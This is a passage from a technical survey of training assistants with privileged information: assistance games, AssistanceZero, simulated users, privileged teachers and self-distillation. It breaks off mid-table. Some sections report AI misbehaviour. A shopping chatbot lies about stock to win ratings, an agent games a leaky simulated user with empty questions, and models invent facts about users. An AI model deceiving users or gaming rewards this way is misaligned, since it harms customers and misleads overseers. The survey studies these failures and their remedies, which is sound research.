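Keeping only the best message for each goal would be even worse. When the judge knows the user's goal, asking is never the best message, so the assistant would train only on correct guesses and learn to guess. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) did select the best of ten conversations for each simulated user, scored by how probable they made an ideal answer written with knowledge of that user. After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. But the conversations consisted of questions up to a preset length, so none could start with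 a lucky guess.

The rankings also don't reflect the penalty for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.6, asking is worth 0.4 and the assistant should guess, but every comparison has the same result as with a penalty of 0.1. No method that uses only the comparisons could make the right choice in both cases.

Rankings favour guessing when one goal is more likely than the other. Suppose 60% of users want A. Delivering A without asking then beats asking in 60% of comparisons, even though its average score is only 0.6 and asking scores 0.9. To maximise its average score, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure what the user wants, but rankings reward it for guessing as soon as one answer is more likely than not.

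Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed this problem in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's preferences but isn't in the data a model learns from, such as who the annotator was. They show that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option (Theorem 3.1). The last column of the table is an example of this voting rule. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average score instead. They also show that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone (Theorem 3.4), as the two prices for a question illustrate.

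One example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. Because rankings give equal weight to the mild preference and the urgent need, the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

Rankings and averages agree in some cases, such as when hidden context adds random noise to each option's score, drawn independently from the same distribution (Theorem 3.2). Clarifying questions break this condition almost by definition, because a good question is worth about the same whatever the user wants, while the value of a guess depends entirely on it.

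Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the Borda result to DPO, which SWEET-RL uses for its second stage. They add that the outcome depends on which alternatives are in the data, a dependence that more data doesn't remove. In one example, two groups of users disagree about two responses, and the response that DPO ranks highest changes when a third response goes from 2% of the data to 4%.

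The error can also favour caution. With three equally likely goals, a question beats any particular guess in two comparisons out of three. But with a penalty of 0.7 for asking, the question is worth only 0.30, while a guess is worth 0.33. Shirali and colleagues give a similar example in which DPO leads to medium-length summaries that no group strongly likes.

One remedy is to average each response's score over the different things a user might mean, then rank the responses. Zhang and colleagues did this for ambiguous factual questions. For each question, they simulated several users who meant different things by it. They scored a clarifying question by the share of these users who ended up with the right answer, and a direct answer by the share for whom it was right. They then formed training pairs from these scores, with ties going to the direct answer so that the model wouldn't ask needlessly.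 In the ask-or-guess example, asking would win by 1 to 0.5. Compared with ordinary preference labels, this method improved the match between the model's answers and the ones users expected by 4 to 5 points for three models. It needs several possible users for each request, but ColBench has only one reference program per task.

Another remedy is to use the scores unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove in an appendix that a policy gradient with the advantages $A(h, a, c)$ is unbiased, as Baisero and Amato had shown for critics in general. But SWEET-RL trains its assistant with DPO, which the proof does not cover.

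### Why SWEET-RL could gain anyway

The first stage of SWEET-RL avoids this problem because the scoring model is given the reference. Both conversations in each pair have the same goal, and that goal is part of the model's input, so the model has no hidden context to average over. The problem can arise only in the second stage, when the assistant learns from the rankings without the reference.

Even there, rankings and averages are less likely to disagree in ColBench than in the ask-or-guess example. A function with many unspecified details has many possible versions, and the untrained assistant gets everything right only 6.9% of the time if it has to answer immediately. For nearly every reference program, both rankings and averages therefore favor a useful question over an immediate answer. ColBench also doesn't penalize questions. Without a penalty for asking in the ask-or-guess example,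 a correct guess only ties with asking and a wrong one does worse, so asking ranks higher there too.

The scoring model's errors may help a little. A noisy judge often misranks two messages whose scores differ by 0.1 but seldom two whose scores differ by 0.9, so the rankings regain some information about the size of the difference. If the judge preferred each message with probability $\sigma(\text{difference in score})$, asking would beat delivering A in 59% of comparisons instead of 50%.

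Many of the pairs also come from late in a conversation. By then the user has answered several questions, most of the remaining candidates differ in how well they use those answers, and a message's ranking depends less on what the assistant can't know. None of these explanations has been tested directly. The obvious test would be to penalize questions in ColBench and train one assistant on the scores and another on the rankings.

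## Learning to find out what the user wants

A privileged judge scores the assistant only during training. The user is present during both training and use, and what users say and do is evidence about what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea into a theory, describing assistance as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. This is now usually called an **assistance game**.

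### Two players, one reward

A parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed. At each step, the person and the robot both see the state, choose their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and see what the other did. Both receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The shared payoff gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

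The robot can treat each of the person's actions as evidence. If $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid h_t) \propto \Pr(\theta) \prod_{k<t} \pi_H(a^H_k \mid s_k, \theta).$$

The assistant that can guess or ask needs an accurate model of how users behave. Suppose that 90% of users who want B say so in their first message, while users who want A never state their preference. If the first message doesn't mention B, the probability that the user wants A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91. Delivering A is then worth slightly more than asking, which is worth 0.9. But if only half of the users who want B say so, the probability is 0.67, and the assistant should ask.

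Training still needs something that scores the result against $\theta$, so an assistance game contains a privileged judge. The game also adds a second player who knows $\theta$ and acts on that knowledge, both during training and in use.

That player may also act differently because the robot is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while after seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should give up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Counting both players' items, starting with one of each yields 51, and starting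 with two of a kind yields $92\theta$ or $92(1-\theta)$, so one of each is the better choice for any $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone would take one of each to mean that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP with one decision-maker, and that the robot needs to know only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. The POMDP is still hard to solve because the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor by using the person's full information.

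### Helping someone build a house

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$. A person builds a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions, but the two can't talk. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each block placed or removed correctly and −1 for each one placed or removed incorrectly. The assistant needs to know little about the goal to dig out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a lot to add the final decorations.

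If the model of the person is fixed, the assistant's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant hasn't yet learned to infer which house the person wants, and most of the blocks it places are wrong, so PPO discourages it from placing any.

Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history and makes four predictions:

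- the probability of each action the assistant might take next
- the value of the history
- the type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's next action

The assistant then plans by simulating possible futures:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples the person's action from the network's prediction.
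3. It works out the new arrangement of blocks and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where the predicted value stands in for later rewards.
5. It updates its estimates for the actions along the way. After 100 such simulations, it favours the actions it has tried most often.

Training moves the network's own action probabilities towards the choices of the search.

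In step 3, the person's action changes the prediction of the house because it reveals something about the blueprint. The assistant chooses its action from the history alone, so given the history, that action is independent of the blueprint and doesn't change the prediction. This independence is also why a baseline can use hidden information without biasing the policy gradient.

AssistanceZero, however, doesn't use a privileged critic. Its value estimate $\hat V(h)$ depends only on the history. The blueprint is used in training to determine the rewards and as the correct answer when the assistant learns to predict the house. The value estimate in the PPO experiments didn't use the blueprint either. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to noisy rewards, which depend on the person's actions as well as the assistant's and can be negative even after a sensible guess. A privileged critic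 might have helped, but they didn't test one. It could also have added noise, because a block can be right in one house and wrong in another, as in the earlier example of a user who wants A or B.

The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that were not in the training set, with a simulated person who imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
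|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the advantage doesn't come from extra computing while the assistant is in use. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

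Predicting the goal wasn't enough on its own. Adding goal prediction to the best PPO version as an extra training task reduced the share built by the assistant from 7.2% to 2.8%. AssistanceZero also uses its predictions to choose actions. Sin and colleagues similarly found that models didn't always act on their beliefs in puzzles. Before training, models gave an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own stated belief still listed several answers. After training on rewards computed from the exact belief, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

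The choice of simulated person mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, and the two that only maximised reward predicted human actions badly, built much faster than people and produced the worst assistants. The best simulated people combined imitation of humans with planning. An assistant trained with one of these cut the simulated person's work from 245 building actions to 179, while one trained to imitate a human helper cut it only to 241.

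Sixteen people then each built one house several times, with different helpers in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an experienced human player's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. The imitating assistant was a weak baseline, though, because it was trained on only nine recorded sessions of human help.

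### Simulated users with something in mind

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as the actions in an assistance game. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. Similar methods already existed, including SWEET-RL and the earlier STaR-GATE, the 2024 method that selected the best of ten conversations.

In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues gave the simulated user a persona, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn who loves indie music. GPT-4 saw the persona and wrote the ideal answer, while the assistant saw only the request and the user's replies. Training the assistant directly on GPT-4's answers made it invent facts about users, because those answers contained details the user had never revealed. Training it on its own answers avoided this.

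Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help with documents, code and maths.

| Method | Assistant sees | Simulated user also sees | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Blocks and both players' actions | The blueprint | The blueprint |
| STaR-GATE | The conversation | A persona | An ideal answer written for that persona |
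| CollabLLM | The conversation | The full request and, for documents, the finished article | A reference solution, length and engagement |

To score a message, CollabLLM simulates how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{MR}(a \mid h, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation} \mid c)\big].$$

This average over possible continuations after message $a$ estimates the action value $Q(h, a, c)$ for a known goal $c$. In practice, the procedure simulates three continuations, each two turns long. The reward $R^*$ is a score for the solution plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

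One user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to split it. A judge that rates only the next message gives a higher score to an immediate program, even though the program relies on wrong assumptions. With simulations of the rest of the conversation, a message that asks about the details scores higher, because it leads to a correct program.

The gains in simulation were modest. The best-known version, online DPO, passed 13.0% of code tests, compared with 11.0% for the same model prompted to ask questions, and its maths accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Ratings of interactivity rose much more, but the model had been rewarded for a similar rating during training.

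Wu and colleagues also trained a version with PPO, which uses the scores themselves, while DPO uses only rankings. The DPO version got higher interactivity ratings on all three tasks. The PPO version did better on documents and code, and worse on maths. Training on rankings therefore didn't stop this assistant from engaging with users, but the two versions started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rankings.

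A test on questions about short stories measured whether the assistant knew when to ask for clarification. Without further training, the code-trained model asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%, so it had only partly learned when clarification was necessary.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, participants were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time on the work. The prompted model asked many unnecessary questions, and people took the longest with it. The study is better evidence than the simulated results, because the participants had rough ideas of their own instead of a finished article to describe. Some still complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

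### Judging advice by how it turned out

A user may know what they want and still misjudge the help they get. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies a shopping chatbot that sees every product's features, while the customer has to ask about them. If the customer needs an 8K television and none is in stock, the chatbot can earn a good rating by claiming to have one, as long as the customer rates it before finding out.

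In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing a simulated outcome. A language model plays the customer and chooses whether to buy. The simulation then reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator compares two such interactions. The difference from an immediate rating is whose beliefs determine the expected benefit $U$:

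$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{immediate rating:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big] \\
\text{hindsight rating:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s, z)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which affects what they do next. In the first line, $z$ also affects what they believe about the product, $b^H$, so the chatbot can raise its rating by creating false hopes. In the second line, the outcome comes from a separate model of the world, $P^W$, which the chatbot's claims don't influence. The simulated outcomes may be inaccurate, but lying doesn't improve them.

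A customer's real benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit to simulated customers below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
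|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at first, so an immediate rating would have missed the difference. However, the participants were shopping to meet a requirement they had been assigned, and they chose from fixed questions with prepared replies. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable product they had missed. A chatbot trained on such ratings might discourage purchases too often.

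### When the simulated user gives the goal away

A simulated user that knows the goal may reveal it too easily. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that exploited this. The agent earned more reward when the user's replies were more informative, and the simulated user answered any general question by revealing the next part of the hidden goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add. This earned high rewards in training but didn't work on harder tasks that required precise questions. The remedy was to train the agent with a stricter simulated user and test it with the ordinary one.

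Other recent work sets explicit rules for what the simulated user may reveal. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the user reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses predefined replies when the assistant asks for more information, because it is hard to keep language models from leaking preferences. But real people volunteer information, so an assistant trained only with strict users might ask about things that a person was about to mention.

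The hidden information can also give the simulated user abilities that a real one lacks. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) shows its assistant only the opening request, while the simulated user has the full specification for a coding task or the author's notes for a writing task. For maths, the simulated user has the reference answer and must not reveal it, but may point out a wrong step. A student who needs help often couldn't do that. An assistant could learn to propose solutions until the user stops objecting, which wouldn't work with someone who doesn't know the answer.

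### When the simulated user is unlike people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Even replacing one simulated user with another can reduce the benefit of training. STaR-GATE's win rate against the original model fell from 72% to at most 65% with one simulated user it hadn't trained with, and to at most 62% with another. Andukuri and colleagues note that these two may have been worse at playing a user.

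Making simulated users less helpful isn't enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the simulated user speaks normally, but the procedure removes some of the information before it reaches the assistant. None of the tested ways of mixing such users into training produced an assistant that served them better than one trained with fully informative users. This may be because the reward depends on the missing information, so the assistant can fail however well it behaves.

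Another approach is to train the simulated users themselves. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them to reproduce 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as gradually changing the requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards them for both staying on task and sounding natural, since a user that sounds natural may drift from the goal.

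A simulated user can also serve as the judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants did better when the simulated user set their rewards than when a separate judge did, and that training took much less computing. But any fault in the simulated user then affects the reward as well as the conversation. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduces faults into simulated users to test whether its quality measures detect them. The faulty users approve broken work, favour one assistant or state every requirement in their first two messages. The first two faults would be especially harmful in a user that sets the reward.

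Tests with real people remain the best check on all of this, provided they measure the effort of answering questions as well as the final result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants by withholding parts of a complete specification and limiting the number of turns, then measures both output quality and the burden on real users.

### Remembering the goal instead of asking

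If a training prompt always comes with the same hidden goal, the assistant can memorise what to deliver after seeing the prompt often enough. In the ask-or-guess example, delivering the memorised answer earns 1 and asking earns 0.9, so training favours memorisation. If the assistant then stops asking on new prompts too, it earns 0.5 on them instead of 0.9. Penalising questions discourages unnecessary ones, but it also increases the advantage of memorising.

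The simplest remedy is to pair each prompt with several goals. If the same opening message comes equally often from users who want A and users who want B, remembering the message doesn't reveal which one the current user wants. STaR-GATE did this by combining each training request with 50 personas. CollabLLM, by contrast, gave each problem a single target, used only 500 training conversations for each kind of task, and went through them eight times in one stage of training.

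The results on new tasks show that these assistants didn't rely on memory alone. CollabLLM asked more questions about stories outside its training, and AssistanceZero helped build unfamiliar houses. But these results don't show how much better the assistants would have been without any memorisation.

AssistanceZero comes closest to a measurement. Its predictions of the blueprint tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the network for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of the house with this penalty and 18.1% without it, and each figure was uncertain by about five percentage points. The difference is therefore suggestive at best, and it concerns overfitting to recent goals in general rather than memorising pairs of prompts and goals.

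A more direct test would keep the training prompts but change the goals behind them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* already tests simulated users by replacing a goal with a plausible variant that differs in one decisive way. An assistant that had learned to ask would discover the new goal, while one that had memorised which goal went with each prompt would deliver what the previous user wanted.

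## Copying a teacher that knows the answer

Many engineers train or prompt a **teacher** that sees the hidden information, and then train the agent to do what the teacher does. This uses the information more directly than a privileged critic or judge, which evaluates the agent's actions. A teacher that sees the full state has nothing to remember or infer, so it is easier to train than the agent. It can give the agent a target for every action, instead of one reward at the end of an episode. Cai and colleagues credit this approach with successes in walking robots and self-driving cars.

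Copying the teacher fails on the ask-or-guess example. A teacher that sees the user's goal delivers the right thing at once and gets a reward of 1. It never asks, because asking would reduce its reward by 0.1 and give it no new information. An assistant that copies this teacher never asks either, but it can't see the goal, so it delivers A half the time and B half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, when asking first would have earned it 0.9.

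### The imitation gap

Imitation usually adjusts the agent to make the teacher's actions as probable as possible. Write $\mu(a \mid s)$ for the teacher's policy. For a given history, the agent's average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\Big[\sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid h)\Big] = \sum_a \bar\mu(a \mid h) \log \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \bar\mu(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[\mu(a \mid s)\big],$$

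and the policy with the highest score is $\pi = \bar\mu$, the teacher's policy averaged over everything the agent can't see. An action that the teacher takes in no state therefore has a probability of zero in the copy, however useful it would be to the agent. More data doesn't change this. Imitation takes the best action for each goal and then averages, whereas reinforcement learning averages first.

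Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved this result and used the term **imitation gap** for the difference between the teacher's policy and the copy's. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, proved a closely related theorem a few months later. Part of the gap is unavoidable. In the example, the copy earns 0.5 less than the teacher, and any assistant that starts without knowing the goal would earn at least 0.1 less.

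Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of doors. The first door has a reward of 1 behind it and opens with a long code that is the same in every episode. The other doors need no code. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the rest hide a penalty of 2, and the reward moves between these doors from episode to episode. A teacher that knows where the reward of 2 is always opens that door. An agent that imitates the teacher without knowing this picks one of the uncoded doors at random. With four doors in all, it earns −2/3 on average, while an agent that had learned the code would earn 1. Reinforcement learning after the imitation would have trouble fixing this, because the agent would first have to unlearn its habit of opening the uncoded doors and then find the code by chance.

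Warrington and colleagues measured the harm from copying a teacher that sees more than the agent in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent can't see where the ice is weak, so it should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, it should first detour to a button that reveals which possible goal is safe. The reward is −2 for each step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

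| Task | Teacher that sees the hazard | Copy of the teacher | Best policy without the hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The agent that copies the teacher crosses the ice in the first task and never presses the button in the second. Tiger Door is the ask-or-guess problem with a much larger penalty for a wrong guess.

### When copying is sound

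Warrington and colleagues prove that imitation leads to the best possible policy if the copy can reproduce every optimal teacher's actions exactly. If even a small mismatch remains, the copy's reward can be arbitrarily bad. Cai and colleagues show that imitation can fall short of the best policy even when observations are informative. For any level of informativeness $\kappa$ below 1, they construct a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which the shortfall is almost $(1 - \kappa)/4$, even with infinite data. For a sensor that is right 85% of the time ($\kappa = 0.7$), that is about 0.075 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

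They also give a condition under which copying is efficient, the **deterministic filter condition**. The first observation must reveal the state, and from then on the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. An agent can then keep track of the state indefinitely, even if no later observation would reveal it alone. The training splits into two easier problems:

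1. Train a teacher that sees the state, with any standard algorithm.
2. Use the recorded states to learn a function that works out each state from the previous one, the action and the observation.

At each step, the agent applies the function and does what the teacher would do in the state it returns. If the function makes one or more mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the agent loses at most $H\varepsilon$ in reward over $H$ steps. This method needs a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computing time. Cai and colleagues' algorithm with a privileged critic needs quasi-polynomial computing time, but it covers harder problems.

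The condition holds when each observation can come from only one state, or when the state changes predictably from a known start. But when it holds, the agent can always determine the state, so it never has a reason to ask. The assistant's opening message violates the condition because it leaves two goals possible.

### Teaching the teacher to ask

One remedy is to retrain the teacher so that copying it pays. Suppose the teacher asks with probability $p$ and otherwise delivers the right thing. Its own reward is $0.9p + (1 - p)$, which is highest if it never asks. The copy's reward is $0.9p + 0.5(1 - p)$, which is highest if the teacher always asks. Warrington and colleagues therefore train the teacher on the copy's reward, in a method they call adaptive asymmetric DAgger, or A2D. It repeats three steps:

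1. Collect episodes, mostly with the agent choosing the actions.
2. Update the teacher by policy gradient to raise the reward the agent would earn by imitating it.
3. Train the agent to imitate the updated teacher.

A2D converges to the best policy for the agent if the updates are exact and the policies are flexible enough. It was the only method tested that reliably found that policy in both grid worlds. In a driving simulator, a child may run out from behind a parked truck, and the teacher had access to whether the child was there. An agent trained to copy this teacher often hit the child. The agent trained with A2D learned more slowly but avoided collisions.

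A2D's second step still uses a privileged critic, which sees both the state and the agent's recent observations. The benefit is that reinforcement learning trains a small network whose input is a short list of coordinates, while the large network that processes images learns by imitation. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the agent failed in both grid worlds within the same budget, with or without a privileged critic. That is evidence for using teachers, although Warrington and colleagues define the usual asymmetric critic as a function of the state alone, the design that failed in Heaven-Hell.

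Where the teacher can't change, the agent can follow it selectively. Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary copy of the teacher that sees only what the agent sees, and check at each point how well it predicts the teacher's action. If the prediction is good, the agent imitates the teacher, and otherwise it learns from the reward. At the assistant's opening message, the copy gives the teacher's choice a probability of only one half, so the reward counts for more. After the user's answer, the copy predicts the teacher perfectly, so the agent imitates it. Across 13 tasks, the method did better than imitation, reinforcement learning, or fixed combinations of the two. *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) also combines a privileged planner's guidance with rewards to train a four-legged robot, because simply copying the planner can hold the robot back where the planner's choice depends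 on facts the robot can't see.

### Searching by elimination

Copying can teach some kinds of exploration without reinforcement learning. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) let the agent try first, then train it to predict from its failed attempts what the teacher would do next. Suppose a reward is behind one of three doors. If the agent has tried the first door without success, the teacher goes to the second in some training episodes and to the third in others, but never back to the first. The agent therefore learns to try one of the two remaining doors and, if that fails, the last one. In effect, it picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence, acts as if it were true, and drops it if it fails. This strategy is known as posterior sampling.

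In simulated robot tasks with limited sensing, this method needed about a hundredth as many interactions as reinforcement learning. A real robot arm with its cameras off learned to find a cube by grasping in different places. It succeeded 40% more often than with plain copying, though in only ten trials.

The method works because the agent finds out whether a door is right by trying it, which is also what the teacher does. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't reduce its uncertainty if the information comes only from actions the teacher never takes. Asking the user is such an action, so an assistant trained this way would deliver A and, if it saw that A was wrong, deliver B. If a wrong delivery carries a penalty of $c$ and the assistant may try again, this is worth $1 - c/2$ on average. That is better than asking only when $c$ is below 0.2. With 100 equally likely goals,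 the assistant would make 49.5 wrong deliveries on average, and $c$ would have to be below about 0.002 for this to be better than asking.

### Corrections the agent can use

Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, adapted privileged teachers to language model agents. In their method, LEAP, the agent writes a short reason before each action. After some initial training on demonstrations, it goes through several rounds:

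1. The agent attempts the training tasks.
2. A teacher, usually GPT-4o, reads the failed attempts along with hidden information about the task, and rewrites the reasons and actions that need correcting.
3. The agent trains on the corrections from all rounds so far.

The teacher is instructed to use the hidden information without revealing it. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the teacher may know that a phone is on a particular desk. If the agent is opening drawers one by one, the teacher corrects it by saying that phones are often on desks, without mentioning where this one is. The agent can apply that advice in a new house.

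The other two tests were WebShop, where the agent shops for a product that fits a description, and InterCode Bash, where it works on files by typing commands. The hidden information was the details of a suitable product in WebShop and the correct command in InterCode Bash.

| Task | Agent | Before LEAP | Best after LEAP | GPT-4o without hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, new games (% solved) | Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
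| WebShop (score) | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash (% solved) | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| InterCode Bash (% solved) | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

When Choudhury and Sodhi say the agents surpass their teacher, they are comparing them with GPT-4o playing without the hidden information. The gain in ALFWorld didn't require a stronger model, since Llama 3 8B also reached 91.8% with a copy of itself as the teacher. In WebShop, self-teaching brought the score only to 39.8, perhaps because the hidden information there is less rich and a weak teacher uses it less effectively.

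The agent's success depended heavily on how openly the teacher used its knowledge. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five sets of instructions for the teacher in ALFWorld, ranging from using almost none of the hidden information to using it freely. After one round, agents solved 73.1% of the games with the most guarded teacher, 91.0% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most open one. The most open teacher gave reasons that the agent had no way to know, such as that a certain stove burner holds the kettle. The agent presumably learned to make similar claims without basis, much as STaR-GATE's assistant invented facts about users when it trained on GPT-4's answers.

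Their theory describes this as a trade-off. For episodes of $T$ steps, the best agent after many rounds satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\mu)}{T} - H(\mu)\,\big(\epsilon + \text{regret}\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best agent, $H(\mu)$ is the largest loss in reward that a single wrong action can cause, and the regret shrinks with more rounds. More hidden information raises the teacher's reward $J(\mu)$ but also raises $\epsilon$. The proposed compromise is a teacher that stays as close as possible to the choices it would make with the hidden information, while remaining within a set distance of those it would make without it. LEAP approximates this teacher through the instructions alone.

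Such a teacher still wouldn't solve the problem for an assistant that needs to ask questions. If the privileged teacher gives asking zero probability, the theory's measure of distance is infinite for any compromise that includes asking. A language model gives most actions some probability, so a prompted teacher might still suggest a question, but the method doesn't reward it for that.

### A model that corrects itself in hindsight

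LEAP's teacher writes new text for the agent to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) instead use the teacher to mark up what the agent has already written. The teacher is the same language model with extra text in its prompt. The model answers a question $x$ with a response $y$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a correct response from another attempt. It then reads its original response again with the feedback in view, and computes how probable each token now seems. Training moves the model without feedback towards these probabilities:

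$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big).$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and the bar means that the gradient doesn't pass through the teacher. The loss acts like a policy gradient in which the advantage of a token $\hat y$ is

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

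In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is that $n$ should not be included. The advantages are close to zero for most of the program and negative around the mistake.

On science questions and tool use, the method averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO, and scored higher in seven of ten combinations of model and subject. On programming problems with error messages, it reached 48.8%, against 41.2%, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the responses.

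However, the loss doesn't include the reward. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that self-distillation therefore changes which policy is best, while a privileged baseline doesn't. The ask-or-guess example shows the difference. The assistant again asks 50% of the time, delivers A 40% of the time and delivers B 10% of the time. Suppose a teacher that knows the user's goal gives the right delivery a probability of 98%, and asking and the wrong delivery 1% each. The table gives the average training signal for each action over the two goals. The self-distillation signals are relative to their mean under the assistant's policy, because only the differences between them affect training.

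| Action | Privileged critic | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | +0.20 | −1.40 |
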